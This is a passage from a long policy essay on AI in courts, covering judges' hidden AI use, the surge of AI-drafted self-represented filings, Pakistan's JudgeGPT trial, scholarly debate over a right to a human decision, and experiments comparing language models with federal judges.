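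Judges are already reluctant to talk about AI, even where no ban exists. Yvonne Campos, a San Diego County judge, told a Stanford conference that only 10% to 12% of the 135 judges surveyed in the county responded, or about 15 people, and that most were unwilling to discuss their use of AI (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). Some of those who didn't respond may have had something to hide, but judges also ignore surveys because they are busy. Campos added that several judges had tried AI and given up because it produced inaccurate information.

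The parliamentary findings suggest the same. Undisclosed use grew even though official guidance in the UK and from the Inter-Parliamentary Union recommends labelling AI text, which shows that advice to disclose often fails. But the findings can't establish that a ban increases hidden use, because that would require comparing courts that ban AI with courts that allow it.

A ban would also persuade some judges to stop using AI. In a hypothetical court, 100 judges each issue 100 rulings. With AI permitted, 60 judges use it, and its mistakes get into 1% of their rulings, making 60 bad rulings. Under a ban, 15 judges use it secretly and check it less carefully, so its mistakes get into 3% of their rulings, making 45. The ban would lead to more bad rulings only if the secret users' error rate were more than four times the open users' rate. This count leaves out any mistakes that AI would have prevented.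 Whether concealment is a good reason to reject a mandate depends on numbers like these, and nobody has measured them in a court.

### More filings, the same judges

A mandate would limit what judges can do with AI while litigants use it freely. Shah and Levy studied 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005 and 46 million entries in the courts' electronic records. For two decades, self-represented litigants brought about 11% of cases. In fiscal 2025 they brought 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, nearly double the average number before AI. According to Law360, the share excludes prisoners' filings.

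The growth is concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the paperwork follows a formula. Patent and securities cases, which require more expertise, show no such growth. The increase appears in 44 of the 50 states, which makes a purely local explanation unlikely. Shah and Levy's sample of complaints supports the link with AI. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 1.0% of the sampled complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

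Some of the surge came from delays at the immigration agency, which gave people a reason to sue, while AI made suing easier. Self-represented filings in the federal district of Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, almost entirely because immigrants asked the court to order the government to process their delayed applications. Online guides recommended filing in the Vermont court, which they described as fast, and using Copilot to draft the papers.

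The extra filings within each case may burden judges more than the extra cases do. Self-represented litigants' cases now produce 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than they did before AI. Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man suing over his divorce, first filed a handwritten complaint. After the court dismissed it, he filed a typed one, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and made 50 further filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz needed 14 pages to dismiss the case again. He told the New York Times that the trend was "an existential threat to the federal courts".

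Some other judges report something similar. Renée Marie Bumb, chief judge of the federal district court in New Jersey, told Law360 that self-represented filings there rose more than 80% between 2024 and the first 11 months of 2026, while the numbers of judges and staff stayed the same. In the District of Columbia, such filings have doubled since 2019, according to Law360, but its chief judge, James Boasberg, said he had not noticed a significant increase on his own docket. He thought AI had made the filings somewhat more coherent, if longer. Shah and Levy also found that cases take about as long as before and end in much the same ways, and the federal courts have therefore coped so far.

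State courts hear most American cases and charge lower filing fees, so the effect there is probably larger. The Stanford researchers found that the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share in San Francisco and notes that neither figure includes debt collection cases.

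Shah and Levy suggest that courts respond by loosening restrictions on federal judges' use of AI in drafting and perhaps by creating a new tier of courts to handle the simplest cases "mostly with AI". They also suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, which would not require AI. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, speaks of a "tsunami" of AI-generated claims and thinks the courts may need AI to deal with it, according to the Bulgarian report *AI искове, AI съдия*. He can imagine automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially if both parties agree, but in the same remarks he warned that a human in the loop could become a rubber stamp.

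### The JudgeGPT trial

The best evidence of what courts would give up under a mandate comes from Pakistan, whose trial courts hold most of the country's 2.26 million pending cases. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half the country's trial judges, to three groups. One group received the tool and training in using it for judicial work. Another received the tool and a general course on technology and law. The control group received only the general course.

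Because two groups had access to JudgeGPT, the researchers could separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of learning to use it. Judges who received the targeted training used it four times as much as those who took the general course. Only about a quarter of all the judges had been familiar with language models beforehand, so the control group's rulings were probably fairly close to human-only.

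In the chat logs, judges mainly asked JudgeGPT to explain legal concepts and help with drafting. Judges with targeted training more often asked it to improve or summarise text, and they asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take the most work to verify and carry a greater risk of hallucination. This difference is also the best argument against a ban that drives AI use into hiding, because a court can't train judges to use a tool it forbids.

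Districts where more judges had the tool and the targeted training resolved more cases. Compared with a district with no such judges, one at the 25th percentile of exposure resolved about 616 more cases a year, and one at the median resolved about 1,848 more, or 6.3% of an average district's yearly total. Judges did not report heavier workloads or more time on research and administration, so longer hours are unlikely to explain the increase.

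The quality of rulings did not visibly decline. Appeals fell slightly in the more exposed districts. The treated judges' opinions contained more text that a classifier attributed to AI, but they were no less readable and received slightly higher scores from a language model whose ratings experts had validated. Mehmood and colleagues estimate a net saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT, or at least $10 on cautious assumptions. They valued the extra cases at the salaries of the additional judges courts would otherwise have had to hire.

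The trial has limits that matter for a mandate. The researchers randomised judges but could count resolved cases only by district, so the main result compares 118 courts rather than 1,559 judges. They checked that exposed and unexposed districts were comparable, and the result held up in several statistical tests. Still, this is a working paper from the team that built the tool, and other researchers may find problems with it.

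Appeals are also a poor measure of quality. People appeal when they notice a mistake, think they can win and can afford to try. If an AI summary left out the tenant's text message and she never realised, the appeal rate would stay the same. A slight fall in appeals makes a large increase in obvious mistakes unlikely, but it is weak evidence about mistakes that nobody noticed. In a stronger test, experienced judges would decide a sample of the same files again, without knowing who had used AI.

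Pakistan also has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 8 in Brazil, 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales, and its trial judges have little help with research or drafting. An American federal judge with law clerks might gain less from the tool. But only some of the judges in a median district had it, so a court that gave it to every judge might gain more.

A mandate could make rulings less accurate as well as slower. American courts grant a huge number of default judgments, mostly without hearing from the defendant, who has failed to respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt collection cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, another 10% required a smaller award,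 and 32% contained errors that should have been corrected before judgment.

In an experiment by Worledge and colleagues, people checking such files with an AI assistant that cited its sources cut errors by up to 62% and worked up to 34% faster. The largest gains were on legal requirements that involve searching through many documents, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept. But nobody in these cases is in the courtroom to point to page 14, so a ban on AI checking would leave the absent defendant with only the overworked reviewer.

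A narrower mandate that kept AI out of fact-finding and legal analysis could still permit much of this help. AI can polish a judge's own prose or check a debt collector's paperwork without taking part in the reasoning. Quebec's guidelines would discourage the polishing because they keep AI away from draft judgments altogether, and the Pakistani results are a good argument against going that far.

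### Rules that courts can't fully enforce

Supporters of a mandate can reply that courts already depend on rules they cannot fully enforce. Judges tell jurors not to research the case, and any juror with a phone can break that rule at home. Courts keep the rule because most jurors will presumably obey it once they understand the reason, and because some breaches are discovered. Furman describes Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) as barring jurors from testifying about their deliberations when a party challenges the verdict. The rule has an exception for outside information, so one juror can report another.

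Judges seem more likely to obey a human-only rule than jurors are to obey the ban on looking things up. They have taken an oath, they have careers to lose, and they already follow other rules in private, such as not discussing a case with only one of the parties. But a judge would be tempted every working day rather than for one trial, and each time she used AI she could gain an evening at home. She would also be harder to catch, because perhaps only one clerk could notice, while a juror sits with several people who might notice that she knows too much. The comparison with jurors supports having a rule even if some people break it, but it doesn't show how many judges would break this one, and courts don't even know how many jurors secretly look things up.

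The penalty would be hard to design. If any use of AI annulled a ruling, every losing party would have a reason to accuse the judge of using it. If AI use had no effect on the ruling, the mandate would be closer to Quebec's advice. A mandate could borrow from the stalled draft rule on deepfakes, under which a party who calls an item fabricated must produce enough evidence to support that finding before the court will look into it. It could require something concrete, such as a citation to a non-existent case, before anyone investigated the judge's chambers. That would protect honest judges from accusations based on unreliable detectors, but careful rule-breakers would mostly escape investigation.

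### A smaller mandate, or more judges

A mandate could apply only to the gravest decisions, such as sending someone to prison or taking a child into care. The filing surge would be a much weaker objection to this rule, because it would exclude consumer credit disputes and most other civil cases. With fewer rulings to protect, a court could also adopt stricter safeguards, such as computers without AI software. But legislators would have to decide what counts as grave. A family can lose its home in a foreclosure, and foreclosures are among the fastest-growing categories of filings. Satterthwaite's point about small claims also applies here.

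Supporters could also accept the loss of productivity and hire more judges. If AI adds 6.3% to a court's output, a court of 100 judges could get the same increase by appointing six or seven more. Pakistan has roughly 3,100 trial judges, according to the trial's figures, so it would need about 200 more. At the pay of $720 to $900 a month that Mehmood and colleagues report, their salaries would cost around $2 million a year, not counting staff and courtrooms. The software is much cheaper, but a country that considered human-only rulings important could afford that sum.

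Hiring works less well against the surge, because a court whose self-represented filings grow by 80% in two years would need new judges faster than most legislatures create posts. The court would probably also have to limit what it reads. Schiltz ordered his court's staff to shred anything further from Sauve, and California has added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants so far in 2026 as in 2022. Such measures can shut out people with good claims, some of whom could not have gone to court at all before AI. The Washington state judge who received an accurate but irrelevant brief would prefer a gentler limit. She told Law360 that two or three pages on who the person is, what they want and why would usually be enough, and a court could put that on a form.

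## The case for the better decision, whoever makes it

Most opponents of a human-only mandate still want a judge to decide each case. Some legal scholars would drop that requirement too. They think people are entitled to a good decision, and that the law should let a person or a machine make it, whichever does it better.

The case builds on a 2020 article in which Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested the possible justifications for a right to a human decision. The article is narrower than its title suggests. It covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as who gets benefits or bail, and leaves out many of the matters that courts settle by trial. Huq wrote it before ChatGPT, about software that predicts one thing, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime.

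He first works out what the right would require. People choose what the software predicts and which data it learns from, so every machine decision already contains some human judgment. He concludes that the right only makes sense if it means a person steps in after the software has dealt with someone's case.

### Correcting one person's case

One possible justification for human-only rulings is that people decide more accurately. Huq thinks the evidence generally favours machines on tasks that both can do. The law guarantees a procedure that keeps errors to an acceptable level, and Huq points out that it doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and so accept that they will convict some innocent people. If software is better at limiting errors, the argument from accuracy counts against human judges.

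Catherine Taylor's case is harder for him because human review seems to be exactly what she needed. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the authorities turned her down. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq answers that reviewers who help people like Taylor also overturn correct decisions. Suppose software turns down 400 housing applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and all 400 ask for a human review. The reviewer corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes but also reverses 5% of the 380 correct refusals, which adds 19 mistakes and leaves four more errors than before the review. This count gives wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equal weight. Anyone who thinks it twice as bad to leave an eligible family without housing as to house an ineligible one would keep the reviewer.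 But Huq warns against ignoring wrongful grants, because an ineligible applicant may take a place from somebody who needs it.

He also objects that richer and better-informed people are probably more likely to ask for a review, whether or not they are right. He adds that an applicant's extra facts change nothing where a rule lists the only facts that count. If the software lacks a fact that does matter, he would rather improve the software for everyone than have individuals complain one at a time.

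In the deposit dispute, that would mean making the software check for changes of address. Later tenants would benefit, but this tenant would still be $1,100 short. Huq accepts this result because he cares mainly about whether the system was flawed, not whether it got one case wrong. That is hard to accept from a court, which exists to decide the case in front of it. Individual complaints can also reveal faults that auditors never thought to test for.

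### Respect, reasons and statistics

The arguments from dignity and participation don't persuade Huq either. A hurried hearing before a powerful stranger who may dislike you and who airs your failings in public can be more humiliating than being judged by an impersonal program. Nobody has a right to mercy, though some people may hope that a human will show it.

He also notes that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A program's designers do have reasons, which they settle in advance. This reply is weak for rulings, because the designers' reasons for treating notices in a certain way don't explain why the tenant lost, and an appeal court can't check them against her evidence.

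Huq takes more seriously the complaint that software judges people by statistics. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screensaver nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, but he would make the same bet if it were red. A friend who looked at the screen would notice the difference. A court that ordered a landlord to pay because nine in ten landlords like him break the law would be like the owner, because it would give the same order whether or not this landlord had broken the law. The landlord would then have no reason to obey the law, since he would pay either way.

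Huq grants that this matters for findings about the past. But most of the government software he discusses makes predictions, and designers can give software individual evidence as well as statistics. Courts spend much of their time on findings about the past, so his concession matters more for them than for the agencies he had in mind. A language model that reads the exhibits is at least using evidence from the case. If it skips page 14 and relies on what usually happens in deposit disputes, it is guessing, as the owner did.

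Human involvement might also have wider benefits, such as slowing governments down, spreading power or leaving room for the law to change. Huq thinks these benefits could justify having a human decision-maker for particular uses, perhaps lethal drones, but not a right that each person can choose whether to use.

In its place he tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Besides matching its confidence to its accuracy, the software must avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He would keep machines away from decisions for which the government has nothing measurable to predict. He would also keep them away from ethical judgments, which he finds in many of the questions that courts decide, so his version of the view would leave most judges in place.

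### What would replace the right

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's analysis. He too accepts that people may do better at "fundamental value choices". For other decisions, he wants governments to design their tools carefully, test them before use and audit them repeatedly. He also expects many people to come to prefer machines. eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers apparently works so well that customers who have a dispute are more inclined to return than those who never do. But frequent shoppers probably have more disputes, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison with courts is also limited because defendants can't choose to go elsewhere.

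*Algorithmic Administration as Constitutional Governance* (Coglianese 2024), written with Orly Lobel of the University of San Diego, suggests that constitutional values may give the public a claim to have governments use AI. Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights*. Where AI outperforms people, she wants a right to demand it and a duty to use it, and in some circumstances a ban on human intervention. She would compare people and machines on performance, access, explainability, ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. She thinks that in most debates people skip this comparison and hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to humans.

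Lobel's model is air travel. International rules require accurate instruments and autopilot where planes fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. But everybody measures altitude in the same way, and the pilots are still on board. She also cites COMPAS, a program that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. She acknowledges the dispute over the program's biases but says the evidence shows that such tools reduce racial bias overall. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more cautious in 2016. As Huq recounts, it let judges use a risk score but held that the score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

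Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, also rejects the right to a human decision, but he wants more human involvement. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he considers the right's aims, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to protect human agency instead, by involving people before, after and above the automated decision. In the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, about software that hires, supervises and dismisses workers, he says a human in the loop might be a good start but often won't work. He adds that the UK would have no general right to a human decision as of January 2026, so it needs other protections.

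The history of the right supports part of his complaint. France's 1978 law barred courts from basing any judgment of human conduct on an automated profile. According to Huq, neither that law nor the 1995 EU directive had much practical effect. A 2025 Verfassungsblog post similarly calls it naive to assume that people make machines trustworthy, since people have many flaws and sometimes serve only as "warm bodies" in the process.

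These writers would disagree about how to handle the tenant's case. Huq would probably not let software decide what counts as sending a list. On questions he did leave to software, the tenant could challenge a badly built system but could not demand human review of her own case. Coglianese would ask whether the court had tested and audited the software. If the software had proved better than judges, Lobel might forbid a judge to change its ruling. Adams-Prassl could keep human review as one safeguard among several. In a court, the others might include letting tenants' groups help set the tests before the software went live and jointly challenge every ruling that relied on an old address.

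They also differ on what the tenant should know. Lobel opposes a general right to be told that AI made a decision, because disclosure can create undue distrust. That position is hard to reconcile with a right to well-tested software, since a tenant who doesn't know that software decided her case has no reason to ask about the tests.

### Measuring a good ruling

To choose the better decider, a court needs a way to tell which one is better, but it can't check a ruling as simply as it can check a measurement. Supporters of automation sometimes compare software to a thermometer. An official who fines a food company for a warm refrigerator has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. That is reasonable for a thermometer because anyone can check it against another one.

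Decisions that rest on a prediction are the easiest to check. A judge deciding on bail, for example, wants to know whether the defendant will return to court. The court later finds out whether the defendants it released came back, but nobody learns what those kept in jail would have done.

A program can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a program assesses 100 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second would miss court. In both places, it identifies 80% of the people who would miss court, and 80% of its warnings are right. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who would have come back in the first neighbourhood, or 20%, and 4 of 80 in the second, or 5%. As long as the neighbourhoods differ in the share of people who would miss court and the program wrongly flags anybody, no adjustment can make all three rates equal. Huq rightly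 says that going back to human judges doesn't solve this, since their mistakes can also affect one group more than another. Somebody still has to make a value judgement about which rate matters most.

Most rulings cannot be checked against a later event. No later event will settle whether posting a list to an address the tenant has left counts as sending it to her. A court might score the software by how often it agrees with experienced judges, but that test favours the software. Suppose 70% of judges would rule for the tenant and 30% for the landlord. Software that always ruled for tenants in her position would agree with a randomly chosen judge 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen judges would agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

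The software would win this contest by always following the majority, even if the minority had the better argument. It would also treat all such tenants alike, which is an advantage, but it could be consistently wrong. The same problem affects one of Huq's main examples of harm from human discretion. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. This is good evidence of inconsistency, but as Huq concedes in a note, deciding which disparities are unwarranted requires a view of why we punish.

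Language models make the problem more pressing. The predictive software of 2020 was poorly suited to moral questions because it needed something measurable to predict. A language model will answer a moral question without any such measure, and there is no agreed way to grade its answer.

Human judges lack the measure too. Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham, argues in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cox, 2026) that the debate over a right to a human decision has overlooked how often judges are uncertain about what they ought to do. The lack of a measure therefore doesn't prove that judges decide better, but it does mean that telling a legislature to use the better decider gives it very little guidance on contested questions.

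### Who corrects the measure

Suppose a court adopts a measure anyway and has auditors check that the software applies the 21-day rule as past rulings did. Over the years, tenants stop leaving postal addresses and rely on text messages, so posted lists seldom reach them. The software would still pass every audit, because the auditors compare it with the old rulings. If judges decided these cases, a tenant could persuade one to read the statute differently, and a higher court could adopt that reading.

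Huq values the ability to revise legal rules but thinks a political system can provide for revision elsewhere. The legislature could amend the statute, or a panel of judges could review the software's standards each year. However, legislatures rarely have time for deposit disputes, and someone would have to tell the panel about the problem. The random checks that a court might use to catch missed cases would also help the panel find problems. A judge's disagreement with the software wouldn't prove the software wrong, but it would help the panel decide what to examine.

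The standard for judging decisions may also change without anybody choosing to change it. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI adjudication will alter what lawyers and the public value in justice. Because it offers efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality, they expect it to encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which depends on discretionary moral judgment, to "codified justice". If they are right, people might rate the software more highly every year partly because it has changed their standards.

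### A right that does not depend on accuracy

Supporters of a right to a human judge can also reject the comparison. People keep the right to vote even if a panel of experts would choose better governments. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, makes a similar argument about construction disputes in which the parties agree to let AI decide. He sees adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment, and asks whether AI's output could ever be legitimate enough for the state to enforce, however good the technology. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, likewise argues that AI can sound like a judge but can't take on a judge's role.

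Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, argues in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that someone who decides another person's fate has power over her. He says letting machines decide may therefore suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above human beings. More accurate machines would not remove this objection. Some supporters of automation propose keeping staff to listen to people whose cases software decides, but this would not remove the objection either unless the staff could change the result.

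Shany accepts that many people might prefer a machine, and he doesn't want to force human judges on anybody. He defends a choice between opting out of an automated decision beforehand and challenging it before a person afterwards. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Bill of Human rights*, which summarises his white paper, includes a right to opt out of fully automated decisions on important issues and a right of access to safe and reliable AI. He and Lobel could therefore agree on giving people access to AI, but not on forbidding human intervention.

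Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, also considers how the right might enter international human rights law. He finds that supporters of new human rights have typically offered a moral case, an analysis of the practical problem and evidence of broad political support. In a December 2023 essay for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, he finds the first two already in place. Political support is weaker because lawmakers seldom claim it, but he expects that to change as more countries adopt the right. An African Union convention containing the right came into force in June 2023, and a revised Council of Europe convention then had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed. Farooqui instead holds that existing fair-trial guarantees already imply such a right, and would make it explicit.

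Shany calls his test mostly descriptive. It explains how rights have gained recognition, so a longer list of treaties would not answer Huq's question of whether this right is justified. Such a list would not answer Adams-Prassl either, because a right can appear in many laws and still achieve little.

People's sense of fairness is a poor foundation for the right, because token human review can satisfy it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was cursory. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. A court that wanted only to reassure people could therefore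 employ someone to approve the algorithm's recommendations with little scrutiny, whereas Shany's argument requires someone who can really overrule the algorithm.

A right to a human judge that doesn't depend on accuracy can still make rulings less accurate. Suppose judges get 10% of deposit disputes wrong and software gets 5% wrong. A tenant who insists on a judge doubles the risk of a wrong ruling. It would seem reasonable to let her if she were the only person affected, but the landlord faces the same risk, and he may not care whether machines rank above people. An opt-out therefore works better for benefits claims, where usually only one person asks for a decision, than for lawsuits. When the parties disagree, the law has to set a limit on how many extra mistakes to accept for the sake of having a human judge, and that limit could reasonably be higher for a prison sentence than for a deposit.

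## How well AI decides cases compared with judges

A court would need to compare how judges and AI decide the same cases before it could assign each kind of case to whichever decides it better. Few researchers have made this comparison. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have made it twice, each time by giving a language model a problem that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

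### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave each judge in their experiment 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judge had to uphold or reverse a conviction, and the briefs focused on one easily understood question of law.

The experiment had four versions, and each judge saw one. In two versions the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically, and in the other two they did not. Within each pair, an earlier decision supported the conviction in one version and favoured the defendant in the other. This design lets researchers measure the effects of sympathy and precedent separately. Judges who followed precedent would uphold the conviction when the earlier decision supported it and reverse it when the decision favoured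 the defendant. Judges who followed their sympathies would reverse more often for the sympathetic defendant, whatever the precedent.

Law professors in a survey expected the precedent to have a stronger effect than the defendant's characteristics. According to the summary in Bownds's *Decision-making* (2017), the defendant's characteristics had a large effect and the precedent had no detectable effect.

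Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal that 31 judges had also decided, and compared the rulings. GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy, the opposite of what the judges did. Law students in the same experiment ruled much as GPT-4o did. According to Tech.co's *Study*, over 90% of GPT-4o's rulings and 85% of the students' followed precedent.

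Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge, as they describe in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post that the language model Claude drafted and they edited. In one attempt they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

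Two features of the experiment make the result less embarrassing for the judges. The precedent was weak, so a judge could give it little weight without defying the law. Each version had only about eight judges, so a couple of votes could change the result. The effect of sympathy is harder to excuse, because a defendant's likeable traits have no bearing on whether he committed a war crime.

### A car crash in two states

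In the second, more ordinary problem, two people who live in Nebraska collide in Kansas, and one sues the other in a third state. The court there has to decide which state's law applies. Wyoming's fixed rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, here Kansas. South Dakota's looser standard is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers who designed the problem took to be Nebraska, where both people live.

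Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. They used eight versions, varying whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska (both parties lived in the other state), and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the rulings, and no evidence that sympathy did.

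For their follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the problem to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the paper's summary, as quoted in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends (*AI jako soudce*), GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%, which would be about 32 of the 61.

A longer account in the French trade press, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, reports that GPT-5 followed the law in all eight versions of the case. Every judge also did so in two versions, both set in Wyoming. Judges did better under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

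A judge can score near 50% without guessing. One who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota one. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a blog, Klerman and Spamann say that judges in the South Dakota versions did tend to apply that law. Calling this an error assumes that South Dakota's standard has one right answer, though such standards exist partly to leave judges some discretion. Discretion does not explain the errors that some judges made in the Wyoming versions, where the rule is clear.

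In their 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann also reported being surprised that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Perhaps those judges thought an injured person should get the full amount. If so, they departed from the law for a reason other than liking one party.

GPT-5's perfect score comes from eight versions of a single problem, which is too narrow a test to estimate how often the model would err across a court's caseload. The draft study had been public for years, so GPT-5 may also have encountered the problem in training. Scores on the same test varied widely between models. According to Computertrends, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, and GPT-4.1 only 50%, which was no better than the judges.

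### Whether strictness is a virtue

Posner and Saran do not think their results show that AI would make a better judge. They argue that experienced judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, so the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength. GPT-4o ruled like the students, so Posner and Saran say it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. In their post, they also doubt that many cases call for strict application of the rules.

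Judges may depart from the law because experience has taught them when to do so, as the comparison with students assumes, or because nobody is grading them. The war-crimes experiment offers little support for the first explanation, since the judges responded to traits that should not have mattered. By contrast, a judge who refused to reward the landlord's bad faith in the deposit dispute could say so in her reasons.

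In an April 2026 lecture, Posner named three obstacles to replacing judges with AI, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. First, AI can't reliably explain its own decisions, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the result. Second, judges work within a hierarchy of courts and under political and social pressures that would be hard to reproduce. Third, models learn from what he calls the official story, the published opinions in which judges present themselves as simply following the law. The third obstacle is in tension with the first, because if judges' opinions hide their real motives, judges can't be relied on to explain themselves either.

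In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), bankruptcy judge Norton and law professor Nancy Rapoport also respond to the first experiment. They accept that GPT-4o followed precedent more closely, but describe judging as more than choosing a result. Rapoport, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thinks AI applies precedents to new facts about as well as a law student, but weighs the factors in an individual case with much less nuance than a judge.

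Cynthia Norton, a chief bankruptcy judge in Missouri, says she would "hold [her] nose" and follow binding law even when it leads to a bad result. She might rule aloud from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote explaining that she dislikes the result but is bound by a higher court. She might also urge that court to reconsider. Before ruling, she warns the lawyers that the decision may hurt them and suggests that they settle. An experiment that records only who won would miss all of this. Her account also casts some doubt on Posner and Saran's defence of judges, since she says she obeys rules she dislikes, though what judges say they do is weaker evidence than what they do in an experiment.

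### The record of a finished trial

Both experiments gave the model a short packet that already contained the relevant facts and law. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas federal judge who uses AI to build timelines, tried something closer to a judge's ordinary work. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After publishing his findings on some of the claims, he gave Merlin, a document-search product that ran on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record without those findings.

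Rodriguez first asked Merlin for findings of fact and conclusions of law on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated the right to free speech. Merlin produced 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the election law and parties who had already left the case. The output also included a general statement that many organisations had standing (the right to bring the claim), without working out which of them could challenge this restriction. Merlin chose the same legal test as the judge, but Rodriguez suspects it did so only because the side proposing that test had filed more briefs.

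He then asked only for facts and named the parties, the disputed terms and the headings he wanted. The result impressed him. Merlin found that one group had cancelled candidate forums and that a teachers' union had switched from canvassing to texts and phone calls. It also found a state official who couldn't say without further research whether a meal counted as "compensation".

Rodriguez acknowledges that he had already done much of the judging when he wrote the second prompt. He asked for findings "showing how" the law had limited the groups' speech, but whether it had was one of the questions in dispute. A judge who wrote that prompt before deciding would probably get a persuasive case for the plaintiffs, and would have to ask separately for the opposing evidence. Rodriguez also doesn't report how many relevant facts the second answer left out, so readers can't calculate an error rate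 from his test.

One comparison in the article does reveal omissions. Rodriguez asked an intern and Merlin to summarise how curbside voting works for people who can't easily enter a polling place. Merlin answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses, while the intern used one witness's testimony from one day. The intern reported that curbside voting can take 45 minutes or more and that the new law requires a private helper to sign an oath. Merlin left out both facts, though they were in the transcript it had, but it did explain how curbside voting differs from drive-through voting, which the intern did not. In a dispute over burdens on disabled voters, the wait and the oath could easily be the facts that matter, like the text message on page 14.

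Merlin's method made omissions like this more likely in the draft findings. The software first wrote 1,685 summaries and then answered from those, so a fact left out of the summaries could not reach the draft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and a current one would probably do better, though nobody seems to have repeated the test on the same record.

### Witnesses and disputed facts

None of these tests examined whether AI would think of the right questions to ask a witness. Even Rodriguez's test began after the witnesses had finished, when somebody else had already chosen the questions and the answers were in the transcript. In the deposit dispute, if the landlord says he never received the text message, a judge can ask to see his phone, or ask why he replied "ok" a minute after it arrived.

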